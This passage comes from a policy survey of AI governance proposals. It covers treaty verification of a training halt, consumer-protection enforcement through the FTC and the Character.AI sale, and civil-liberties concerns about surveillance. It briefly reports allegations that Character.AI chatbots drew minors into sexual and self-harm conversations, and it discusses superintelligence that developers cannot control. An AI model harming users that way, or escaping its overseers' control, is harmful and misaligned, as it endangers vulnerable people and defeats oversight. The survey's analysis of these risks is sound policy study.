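| Inspection agency | International inspectors in companies or data centres | The UN Security Council, if the agency follows the IAEA's practice |
| Certification of countries | Minimum standards at home and audits of their regulators | Members, by closing their markets and perhaps withholding chips |
| Joint laboratory | Shared money, staff and technology, and limits on rival projects | Nobody, unless a separate agreement provides for it |
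| Treaty that halts development | A ban on large training runs, monitored chips and limits on research | Members, through sanctions and in extreme cases by disrupting a project |

Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their plan because arms control is slow and often fails. That makes the plan easier to agree on, but it does not reassure a government worried about a rival's military project. They are mainly trying to stop harm from spreading from badly regulated countries, and certification may be enough for that.

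### How inspectors would verify a halt

The MIRI agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would rule out new models on that scale. People could keep using existing models. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

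Neither country would trust the other's word, so Scher and colleagues describe how members would check:

1. Intelligence agencies and police find existing AI chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity consumption, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers.
2. Owners move the chips into monitored facilities. Nobody may keep a cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, anywhere else. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.
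3. Members track new chips from the factory, which is easier because few factories make them.
4. Inspectors with physical access to the chips establish whether they are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this work.
5. Inspectors check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. A new method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.
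6. Members interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, to find out whether anyone is secretly improving AI. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The limits on research are the most intrusive part of the plan, but the limits on chips would not last without them. Better methods have cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold each year, so the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. Barnett cites estimates of progress as high as 60-fold a year, which would shorten that to about eight months.

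### Could governments lose the ability to act?

*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, considers what would happen if governments waited to restrain AI. Barnett argues that several developments could make a halt far harder or even impossible. He sorts them into four groups and judges how easily governments could reverse each development. The table gives one example from each group.

| Group | Example | Could governments reverse it? |
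|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | Smuggling and stockpiling leave too many chips untracked | With difficulty |
| Weaker training thresholds | Better algorithms let small clusters train dangerous models | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models already exist | Somebody trains a model that can automate AI research | Almost impossible |
| Loss of political support | Countries refuse to admit inspectors | Yes |

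A dangerous model is hard to deal with once trained, because a developer might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train it but only a few to run it. Governments would therefore have to monitor much smaller clusters. Ordering the developer to delete the model would not solve the problem, since training leaves many copies on different machines and a government could not prove to its rivals that every copy was gone.

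Barnett's classification gives advocates a reason to prepare even when governments are unwilling to act. An unwilling government may change its mind after an accident, but it cannot undo researchers' knowledge of an algorithm. Winter and Bullock also want governments to keep their options open, but they focus on expertise and institutions, while Barnett focuses on chips. He wants governments to track AI hardware, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in few places, pay for better monitoring devices and start sharing information with rivals, none of which would halt AI development.

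Barnett's argument about timing is less persuasive. He says that nobody can see a point of no return in advance, so governments should act early. The same reasoning would apply in any year, so it does not show that time is running out now. His evidence of trends is better. The number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and companies keep publishing ways to train one model across scattered clusters. Preparing could also have drawbacks. Barnett suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and having them rent computing power instead. That would bring business to the largest cloud companies, which should worry anyone who fears that safety rules protect incumbents.

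### Borrowed competence

An international body has no spies, police or army of its own. Under the MIRI agreement, members' intelligence agencies would find the chips and members would impose the sanctions. Under certification, national regulators would supervise the companies, and Trager and colleagues admit that a few private organisations have most of the expertise to write standards. The IAEA refers violations to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. If governments lack the skill or the will to control AI, an international body would probably lack them too.

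Advocates can answer doubts about governments' skill fairly well. National regulation needs a government that is willing to look hard for faults in its own country's companies. Under a treaty, American and Chinese intelligence agencies would look for violations by the other country, which both would have strong reasons to find. The MIRI agreement supports these independent checks so that neither country has to rely on a neutral inspectorate. Finding chips also takes less knowledge of AI than judging whether a model is safe, though checking what the chips are doing would take a good deal. Countries with few experts could ask the international organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues to monitor companies for them.

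Some safety advocates turn to international bodies because they think a government that refuses to act alone might still act with others. Barnett cites as a precedent the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He also expects that leaders worried enough to stop their own companies would punish violators of an agreement.

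But START left both countries with large arsenals, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed much. One hidden project that produced superintelligence would defeat the purpose of a halt, so inspectors would have to be much more thorough. The precedent also applies only if both sides want restraint. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement, and propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence and share information. Those steps might show whether leaders who understand the danger become willing to act, as Scher and colleagues expect, or decide that they need to win.

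### Would such a body have too much power?

Inspectors who can find every large cluster of chips and question researchers about their work could also serve an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates this risk, but they think the present course is worse because a private company might build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. To limit the risk of abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, control by several countries and openness about how officials use those powers. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research.

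Their comparison depends on somebody being able to control a superintelligence, which they consider unlikely on the present course. A reader who agrees with them should worry more about extinction than about tyranny, and might accept intrusive inspections if survival required them. Those inspections would bring a much smaller benefit if superintelligence is distant or fairly easy to control, as other readers believe. Richard Ngo's fear that strong AI rules could lead to totalitarianism is therefore hardest to dismiss for people who think catastrophe is fairly unlikely.

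The designers of an international body must also decide which countries would hold power. Limiting the Executive Council to two members would speed up decisions but leave other countries under rules they could not change. Trager and colleagues would give seats on the board to countries without frontier companies, as well as to technical experts and civil society. They also warn that a country might use the monitoring body to obtain another country's technology.

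### The Paris Call and Guterres's call

In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). A weaker agreement followed in Paris on 9 November, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), also known as the Paris Call. In it, companies promise to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. They also promise to disclose known risks and support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents.

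The Paris Call sets no deadline, penalty or common limit on risk. Signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards, but national authorities must set or recognise those standards. The United States, home to several of the companies that signed, has no binding federal standards for frontier models. Like the promises that companies made in Seoul, the call depends on each signatory's good faith. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the call could not reassure either of the two leading countries about the other.

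Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The request is not binding, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he called institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, "not adequately equipped" to deal with power moving from governments to companies. He argued that the UN should still lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world.

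President Emmanuel Macron of France told the same summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. Like certification, his proposal relies on control over market access. If enough large markets joined, it could put pressure on American companies even without Washington's participation. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and wanted to buy models only on that condition. Barbados could ask for that without a treaty, but it is so small a customer that a company could lose its business without much harm.

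## What do consumer protection advocates ask government to do?

The United States already has laws against deceptive business practices, discrimination and monopoly. Many consumer protection advocates want officials to start by applying these laws to AI, which doesn't require a treaty or a new agency.

Three American groups set out this approach in August 2023, in *Zero Trust AI Governance* (AI Now Institute, 2023). AI Now studies the power of the AI industry, Accountable Tech campaigns against the largest technology companies, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) works on privacy. They released the framework a day before a hacker convention where AI companies had agreed, at the White House's urging, to let the public test their models (Accountable Tech, 2023).

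### Three principles

The groups want government to:

1. Enforce existing laws immediately and vigorously.
2. Write bright-line rules that officials can administer easily.
3. Make companies prove, at each stage of a system's life, that it is not harmful.

The call to enforce existing laws reflected a belief that agencies already had much of the legal power they needed. The groups cited the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, among others, and the broad mandate of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to protect consumers. They were suspicious of anyone who wanted to start by creating a new agency. Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency three months earlier, and the groups counted such requests among the industry's tactics for delaying accountability.

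Consumer protection advocates want bright-line rules because they think enforcement agencies have too few resources to administer complicated ones. In their view, rules that rely mainly on audits, especially audits by the company itself or its contractors, strengthen the largest companies, burden small businesses and make enforcement harder.

An agency that is short of staff and cannot impose huge fines has good reason to want rules that make cases quick to prove. Suppose a company expects to make $10 million from an illegal practice. If the agency catches one violation in 20, the penalty must exceed $200 million to make the practice unprofitable. If a simpler rule lets the same staff catch one in five, the penalty only has to exceed $50 million.

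The groups want government to ban emotion recognition, social scoring, advertising based on surveillance, and the fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers. They also want it to stop the dominant cloud companies from owning large-scale commercial AI. Some of their other proposed bans, such as those on predictive policing and facial recognition in public places, would restrict governments as well as companies.

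Some of these rules would be easier to administer than others. An official can find out who owns an AI company without understanding its models. A ban on fully automated hiring is harder to enforce, because an employer could have a manager approve every decision the software makes, and someone would have to judge whether the manager was really deciding. The groups would also forbid companies to collect sensitive data beyond what is "strictly necessary" for a service, and officials and companies could argue for years about what counts as necessary.

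Because they believe agencies are poorly funded, the groups also want companies to bear the burden of proof, rather than agencies or the people an AI system has hurt. Before release, a company would have to document the foreseeable risks, show that the system works as advertised and demonstrate that it complies with the law. After release, independent auditors with full access to the system would check it every year. The groups accept audits as an addition to firm rules but not as a replacement.

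The Zero Trust framework would be difficult to administer because an agency would have to review the proof that companies submit. Licensing frontier models would involve about five companies, but this framework would apply to large AI models and also to automated decision systems, which could include every program that screens job applicants. An agency without the money to investigate a few companies after the fact would have trouble approving thousands of products beforehand. As with licensing, an overloaded agency would at least delay harmful products, but it would also delay useful ones, which would hurt the businesses that offer them.

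### From complaint to order

In April 2023 the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's civil rights division issued a joint statement on automated systems. The groups cite it for the point that the law contains no exemption for AI. Enforcement usually goes like this:

1. A complaint, a news report or an official's own work alerts an agency to a possible violation.
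2. The agency opens an investigation. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and it can also study a whole industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.
3. Staff compare what the company did with what the law requires.
4. If they find a violation, the agency settles with the company or takes it to court. The resulting order can impose a penalty and tell the company what it must stop doing or undo.

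In 2022 the FTC took action against the company formerly known as Weight Watchers for illegally collecting children's sensitive data. In an unusual remedy, the company had to delete both the data and any algorithms it had built from them. The Zero Trust groups praise this remedy because it can deter companies that would simply pay a fine. It also requires little technical knowledge, since the agency had to establish how the company got the data but not how its algorithms worked. For the same reason, the remedy doesn't help against a dangerous model whose developer obtained its data lawfully.

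AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do* criticises this way of enforcing the law because it leaves the hardest work to organisations with few resources, and because people often need access to a public platform before anyone takes up their case. Enforcement also often comes "too late to effectively remediate" the harm. AI Now therefore regards vigorous enforcement as a starting point, and wants companies to face scrutiny before they sell their products.

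Some opponents of new regulation also favour using existing law. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) recommends applying the laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while researchers gather evidence, because it fears that premature rules would impose irreversible costs. The Zero Trust groups don't think existing law is enough for now, so in addition to enforcing it they want strict new laws on privacy, competition and AI.

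### A weaker Federal Trade Commission

The groups wrote their framework when they thought the FTC was willing to act and mainly lacked money. The agency has changed since then.

The FTC's budget was $430 million in 2023. In 2025, Jody Godoy of Reuters reported that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had told a House panel that 94 employees had left that year and 1,221 remained. He said the agency could manage with 1,100, partly because it had moved away from writing rules. The Zero Trust groups had wanted the FTC to use its rulemaking on commercial surveillance to strengthen its position, so the move away from rulemaking was a loss for them regardless of staffing.

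The agency then proposed a smaller budget for 2026 that would cut more than $18 million and 32 posts from its Bureau of Consumer Protection (National Law Review, *FTC’s Proposed Budget Trims Staff*, 2025). Congress approved $383.6 million and 1,100 posts for the whole agency, and for 2027 the FTC has asked for $426.7 million and 1,183 posts (National Law Review, *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027*, 2026). Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency needed the increase for expensive lawsuits and for antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals. The budget for privacy and identity protection would stay nearly flat, at $17.8 million and 71 staff.

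The FTC has also lost much of its independence. President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, one of its Democratic commissioners, in 2025. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that a president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). Lawyers at the firm Wiley expect greater presidential control to make enforcement change more from one administration to the next (*FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, Law360).

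By September a senior House Democrat was questioning whether a weakened FTC could take on new duties against scams (Bracken, 2026, *House advances bill putting ‘undermined’ FTC at center of scam-fighting efforts*). More money would help with the staff shortage that the Zero Trust groups described. It would do little if the agency's leaders had other priorities, or if the president could remove commissioners for pursuing a company the president wanted left alone. Bright-line rules might help somewhat, since they make it easier for the public to see when officials are ignoring a violation.

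### Drug approval as a model

In AI Now Institute's *FDA for AI* (2024), a group of former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and others considered what AI policy could learn from the FDA, the drug regulator. The full study, AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), followed in August and takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

The study's main finding is that a regulator has the most power before a product reaches the market. A drug company cannot sell a drug without the FDA's approval, so it has a strong reason to do whatever research the agency requires. The FDA can also order recalls and watch for side effects, but its influence falls sharply once doctors are prescribing the drug.

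Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, has argued that approval rules also produce knowledge, because nobody knew much about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. A requirement to prove safety might likewise lead AI companies to develop better tests, which partly answers the objection that AI testing is too immature for approval rules. This answer is weaker if the obstacle is the science itself, as Carpenter and Ezell thought, because funding research does not guarantee that it will succeed.

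AI Now thinks drug-style approval suits particular applications better than the general models they are built on. An official can ask whether a diagnostic tool detects a disease, but nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with a model that people use for thousands of purposes. For general models, the study suggests looking to how financial regulation treats systemic risk, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan later did when they compared AI developers to banks. At a minimum, AI Now wants developers to document their general models and training data so that others can evaluate the products built on them.

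AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter*, which covers the challenges, identifies several obstacles:

| Obstacle | Why it is hard | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the AI market | Nothing makes AI companies declare themselves, and a broad definition would include Walmart | Define it by commercial release, by level of risk or by a company's role in the supply chain |
| Weak penalties | Many firms are so large that fines are a minor expense | Control entry to the market |
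| Hostile courts | Since June 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law | Have Congress expressly give the agency power to interpret the law |
| Free speech claims | Companies may argue that disclosure duties violate the First Amendment | Limit the duties to factual, uncontroversial information |
| Capture | By one estimate, company fees pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work, and officials often move to industry | Design the agency on the assumption that industry will try to influence it |

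Unlike a drug regulator, an AI regulator would also probably have to rely on companies it oversees for the cloud computing it needs to test large models. The main American suppliers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose own AI products it would have to judge.

An approval system for AI would also cost far more than the enforcement agencies have now. The FDA had $7.2 billion in 2024, according to AI Now Institute's *The Food and Drug Administration*, about 17 times the FTC's budget the year before. That ratio exaggerates the gap, because the FDA does much more than approve drugs. Industry fees could pay for the system, but they might make the regulator answer to the companies it reviews.

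Some safety advocates also want government approval before release, but for a different reason. Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for models that might cause harm on a very large scale. AI Now's argument would still apply if every harm were small, because it rests mainly on who has the information, who can afford to investigate, and what makes companies comply. AI Now also wants companies to prove that a product works and that its benefits justify its risks, so a useless hiring tool could fail even if it posed no danger. A frontier licence would mostly assess danger, and would apply to the general models for which AI Now considers drug-style approval least suitable.

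### The states and Character.AI

State attorneys general can enforce consumer law when federal officials do not. They had an unusual opportunity to do so in October 2026, when Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. The company had faced allegations that its chatbots drew minors into sexual conversations and discussions of self-harm, and it planned to auction its platform, including users' private chats.

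Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine user data conditions for the Character.ai sale, but the company's draft contract left out all nine (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The states did persuade the court to order the appointment of an ombudsman, who would examine how the sale would affect users' privacy (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

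On 23 November a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general filed a formal objection to the sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) lists their grounds. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data. But the company had told users that it did not sell personal information for money, and federal law forbids sharing the data of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. The attorneys general also complained that the company had told bidders about safety failures and legal risks that it had not disclosed to the court.

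They asked the court to reject the sale terms and the leading bidder, a company formed the day before Character.AI chose it. But once the bidder identified its financial backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, the judge approved the bidder and the ombudsman withdrew an objection to it.

The bidder won the auction with an offer of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the buyer will keep the service running and receive user data so that people can keep their accounts and chats. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Pressure from the states probably helped secure that exclusion, since they were still objecting to the sale of minors' chats a week before the auction. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

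The attorneys general could make their case without understanding how the chatbots worked. They compared a promise in a privacy policy with the terms of a contract, and cited a simple rule about children's data. They could also object before the sale happened, because a bankrupt company needs a judge's permission for such a sale. Few consumer cases allow officials to object in advance, and the chatbots' alleged harm to minors had already happened.

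### Paying down "regulatory debt"

Asad Ramzanali, a former deputy director of the White House science office, and Anna Lenhart argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) that the United States has relied on old laws for too long. Their idea of regulatory debt comes from software, where programmers who are short of time take shortcuts that make later work harder, until they have to stop and rebuild. Governments build up regulatory debt in a similar way when they apply laws written for other purposes and industries to a new technology instead of passing laws suited to it.

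The advocates' best example is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. The government was evidently willing to act and had found a law that allowed it to, but outsiders could not easily tell what standard the companies had failed or later met.

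Ramzanali and Lenhart think laws covering a few frontier developers may be necessary but will leave out too much, because AI companies also depend on data, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, markets that Congress never properly regulated. They want a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection together. They doubt an industry body could do the agency's job. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, but FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and works under a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

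In an interview for the Roosevelt Institute's *The Race to Regulate New Tech* (2026), Ramzanali said government had "lacked the capacity and desire" to use long-standing laws on the technology industry. He also thinks people's skill at enforcing rules has declined. He prefers rules that demand little skill, such as a ban on surveillance-based business models instead of a right to opt out of tracking company by company. His position is therefore close to that of the Zero Trust groups, although he wants a new agency, which they treated as a possible delaying tactic. Three years after they raised that concern, the FTC is weaker, and it is harder to argue that existing agencies would act sooner than a new one.

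One objection is that laws written for a particular technology also go out of date, as Congress's 1992 law on home audio taping did. This objection fits Dickinson's case for general law. An expert agency could update its rules more easily than Congress could amend a law, if Congress clearly gave it the authority and the courts upheld that authority.

A new agency would also have the FTC's problem with independence. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) says he wants a five-member AI commission protected from political pressure. But he thinks Congress probably can no longer create an independent one after the Supreme Court's decision. He suggests that a president might publicly promise not to remove its members without cause, though nobody could enforce the promise.

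### Does this come too late for a catastrophe?

The safety advocates' objection to fines and lawsuits, that they come too late for an irreversible disaster, also applies to the FTC's orders.

The Zero Trust groups can reply that they never meant to rely on enforcement alone, since they also want companies to prove their systems safe before release. Jesse Lehrich of Accountable Tech argued that the scale of the possible harm was the reason to move quickly, and rejected the idea that AI was too complex for government to regulate. Government can sometimes act early under existing law too, because a company that lied to customers about its safety tests might be guilty of deception long before its model hurt anyone.

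This reply works well for dangerous products but less well for a model that is stolen or used internally before its release, which worried Anderljung and colleagues. A rule about what companies may sell would apply too late to prevent either. AI Now's study also leaves open how an official would establish that a general-purpose model was safe.

The groups' proposals about market power are a better answer. Sarah Myers West of AI Now wanted "structural interventions" to reduce the pressure of the AI race before it caused widespread harm. If cloud companies could not own large-scale AI businesses, Google would have to separate its models from its cloud, and Microsoft and Amazon would have to give up their stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. The race might slow with less money from the cloud companies. Officials could enforce the rule by checking ownership. But Congress would have to pass it first,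 and it would not slow developers in other countries.

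## How do civil liberties advocates plan for a government that may abuse its power?

Civil liberties advocates often agree with consumer protection advocates that officials should use their powers more against companies that break the law, but they also worry about how officials themselves use AI. Police use it to identify people by their faces, and welfare agencies use it to help decide who gets benefits. A more competent government could do both more thoroughly and still treat people unjustly, so these advocates look for ways to restrain officials as well as equip them.

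### When a shortage of staff protects people

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argued to a House subcommittee in June 2026 that many protections against surveillance used to depend on how difficult it was (Guariglia, 2026, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*). Following one person took a lot of work, and nobody could reconstruct where that person had been years earlier. Phones and data brokers now supply the records, and AI can combine them. A language model could infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque from their visits to its website, their reactions to its social media posts and their phone's location during services. The ACLU of Massachusetts similarly warns that the number of people a government employs no longer limits how many it can watch.

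The Federal Trade Commission is a weaker regulator because it lacks staff, but a lack of government staff also used to make mass surveillance impractical. People concerned mainly with surveillance therefore have less reason to welcome a better-equipped state.

Guariglia also worried about AI that works badly. Officials may accept a system's conclusion without checking it, and secrecy can hide any mistake from the public and Congress.

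His example of the National Security Agency (NSA) shows how a skilled agency can still put people at risk. The NSA found flaws in widely used software and kept some secret to use for spying. Criminals and hostile governments later used the same flaws. Two days before the hearing, President Trump signed the order that gave the NSA its role in judging frontier models, and the agency has its own uses for a model that finds software flaws.

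### What EFF has asked for

EFF opposed licensing well before its dispute with the Trump administration. EFF's 2023 *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* rejected the idea that AI regulation was necessary to avoid catastrophe. It supported rules on particular uses, such as automated decisions about jobs, housing and criminal justice, and urged Congress not to regulate the underlying technology. EFF thought limits on computing power would be nearly impossible to enforce, and expected a licensing commission to leave AI development to the largest companies. It also defended open-source AI, partly because having more experts outside those companies would help officials with oversight. These arguments are about enforcement and market power, and have little to do with officials abusing a licence.

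In March 2025, EFF advised the new administration on its AI Action Plan in *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025), which focused on how government buys AI. An agency must often publish a proposal and invite comments before it changes the rules for a benefit. EFF wanted agencies to follow the same procedure before adopting software that informs decisions about benefits, since the software can affect who gets them as much as a new rule would. It also asked agencies to favour tools that outsiders can inspect.

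EFF wanted narrow rules for generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. It said lawmakers should ask whether a harm is documented, whether a rule would reduce it, whether the rule can adapt as technology changes, and what else it would affect. For example, a duty to watermark AI-generated images might do little against disinformation if people can remove the marks. EFF also opposed "AI licensing" in these comments, by which it meant requiring developers to buy licences for copyrighted training material, not requiring them to get permission to build a model.

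EFF wants to keep AI out of some government decisions, and its *Smart AI Policy Means Examing Its Real Harms and Benefits* (2026) lists arrests, deportations, foster care placements and denials of important benefits. A system trained on biased past decisions will tend to repeat them, and EFF doubts that having a person approve each result solves this.

### The Anthropic dispute

According to EFF's *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (June 2026), the government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models to kill people autonomously or spy on Americans. The label effectively barred agencies and contractors from doing business with Anthropic. A court suspended the sanctions while the case continued. EFF and its allies argued in a brief that the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its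 public refusal. MLex's *US risk designation against Anthropic a 'temper tantrum,' EFF, others say* (2026) quotes their warning that leaving the sanction in place would signal to businesses that the government will use any means, "lawful or otherwise", to punish them.

The Commerce Department's export controls came next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a letter that reached Anthropic late on Friday 12 June and told it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut the models down for everyone.

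EFF objected that other models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing, and called export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse". But it acknowledged that these controls might have been a misguided security measure rather than a punishment. Anthropic had said that its first Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, which could innocently explain the uneven treatment. Without a published standard, outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right.

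EFF's distrust of such controls goes back to the 1990s, when it challenged limits on exporting encryption software and helped establish that the First Amendment protects code as speech. So its concern about abuse of power in 2026 was not new, although it had not given this as a reason for opposing AI licences in 2023. EFF has also become slightly more open to regulation since 2023, and now accepts that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may justify limited rules. Industry ties seem unlikely to explain its views, since corporate sponsors provide less than 5 percent of its funding.

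### Disagreements among rights groups

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also concentrates on uses of AI. Its *Your Questions Answered* (2026) calls for strict standards when AI affects people's lives, whether a bank, an employer or a government agency uses it. The ACLU wants more disclosure and new rules, and points out that existing laws against discrimination apply whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

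The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) disagrees with EFF more sharply. EPIC has told the federal government that AI should not be exempt from the kind of safety regulation that covers drugs and airlines. It also helped write the Zero Trust framework, which would require companies to prove their systems safe before release. EFF's Guariglia told Congress that AI companies should be able to release new models without asking permission.

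The two groups still cooperate when they think government is overreaching. In August 2026 they joined the Center for Democracy & Technology and the research group Upturn in asking the federal purchasing agency to remove "unbiased AI" requirements from its contracts. EPIC's *Government AI Use* calls the requirements ill-defined. Vague requirements could let officials drop a supplier whose model gives answers they dislike. EFF, like most of the safety groups, has also opposed attempts in Congress to override state AI laws.

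### Why a licence or a register can look dangerous

Licensing would let officials stop a dangerous model, but also delay the models of a company that had refused to help with surveillance. They could cite national security and keep the evidence classified. Requiring licences only for the most powerful models would spare hobbyists and small firms. But it would still cover the companies whose models the Pentagon most wants to use, so officials would have the most leverage over the companies they had the strongest reason to misuse it against.

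Officials could use a central register of models to find people to pressure, though it seems milder because it stops nobody from releasing a model. If the register covered open-source projects, programmers would have to identify themselves to the government before publishing their work. Civil liberties advocates are much happier with registers of the AI that governments use. Danes je nov dan, a Slovenian group affiliated with the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), wants a public list of every system in the public sector, including those for policing and national security. EDRi's *The AI Act isn’t enough* (2025) sets out the group's proposals.

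Safety advocates can reply that government already has the power EFF fears. Rozenshtein, a legal scholar who does not write for a safety group, makes this argument most clearly. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his view that the United States can treat frontier AI as a national security asset but has no coherent law on when or by what standard to do so. Congress could require officials to give reasons, limit the grounds for stopping a model and let the company appeal. A licensing law with those limits might have protected Anthropic better than having no licensing law did.

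A licensing law that sets a standard for officials to meet is a good answer to the complaint about arbitrary power, provided that Congress also restricts older powers such as export controls. Otherwise officials who could not meet the standard could go back to using those powers.

Safety advocates can also object to EFF's alternative. Guariglia argued that government could address AI's new security risks by making its own computer systems harder to attack. That would help against hacking, but it would do nothing about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and probably little about one that its developer cannot control. EFF gives such catastrophes much less weight than safety advocates do, so it sees less risk in denying government the power to stop a release.

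### Warrants and notice

Civil liberties advocates can rely on some old methods for restraining officials, such as the warrant. To get one, an investigator must persuade a judge that there is good reason for a search. The judge needs little knowledge of AI to decide whether the police have evidence against a suspect.

Agencies can buy personal data from brokers without the warrant they would otherwise need to collect it. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would forbid such purchases. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in 2024, but Guariglia was still asking Congress to enact it two years later. He also wanted Congress to reform Section 702, a surveillance law under which the NSA makes companies hand over communications. The FBI has searched those communications for information about at least several thousand Americans without a warrant.

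Notice matters because people cannot appeal against a decision without knowing how officials reached it. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) reports that Miami police used face recognition to arrest protesters but wrote only that they had identified the protesters by "investigative means". Defence lawyers did not know about the face recognition until reporters told them. A lawyer who knows about a face match can question its accuracy or ask whether the police looked for other evidence.

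### How well have bans worked?

A ban is a bright-line rule, so a court should need little technical expertise to enforce it. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). More than a dozen other cities followed.

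The Markup examined 17 face recognition bans and found six cities where, by officials' own account, police could still get results from someone else's software. Pittsburgh's ban did not cover databases and technology run by another government body. Police in Madison, Wisconsin, could use matches that businesses gave them. In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief thought he could accept matches from businesses and outside agencies. An ACLU lawyer disagreed, because the ban forbade the police to spend any resources on face recognition, including staff time.

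San Francisco's face recognition ban also did not cover outside agencies. In 2020 the city's police circulated a photograph of a suspect, and a regional intelligence centre ran it through face recognition software and sent back a name. City officials objected, though the police said several officers had already recognised the man. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition* reports a later *Washington Post* investigation, which found that San Francisco police had asked others to run at least five searches, none successful. Police in Austin, Texas, which also has a ban, had made 13 requests to a neighbouring department.

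Those are small numbers for large cities, and the bans may well have prevented many more searches. But the true figures could be higher, because reporters can count only the requests they discover. San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, said, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it." Mohammad Tajsar, an ACLU lawyer in California, blamed the exceptions in the bans and expected police to use any exception lawmakers gave them. Portland, Oregon, tried to close one route around its ban by also prohibiting face recognition in shops, restaurants and other businesses open to the public.

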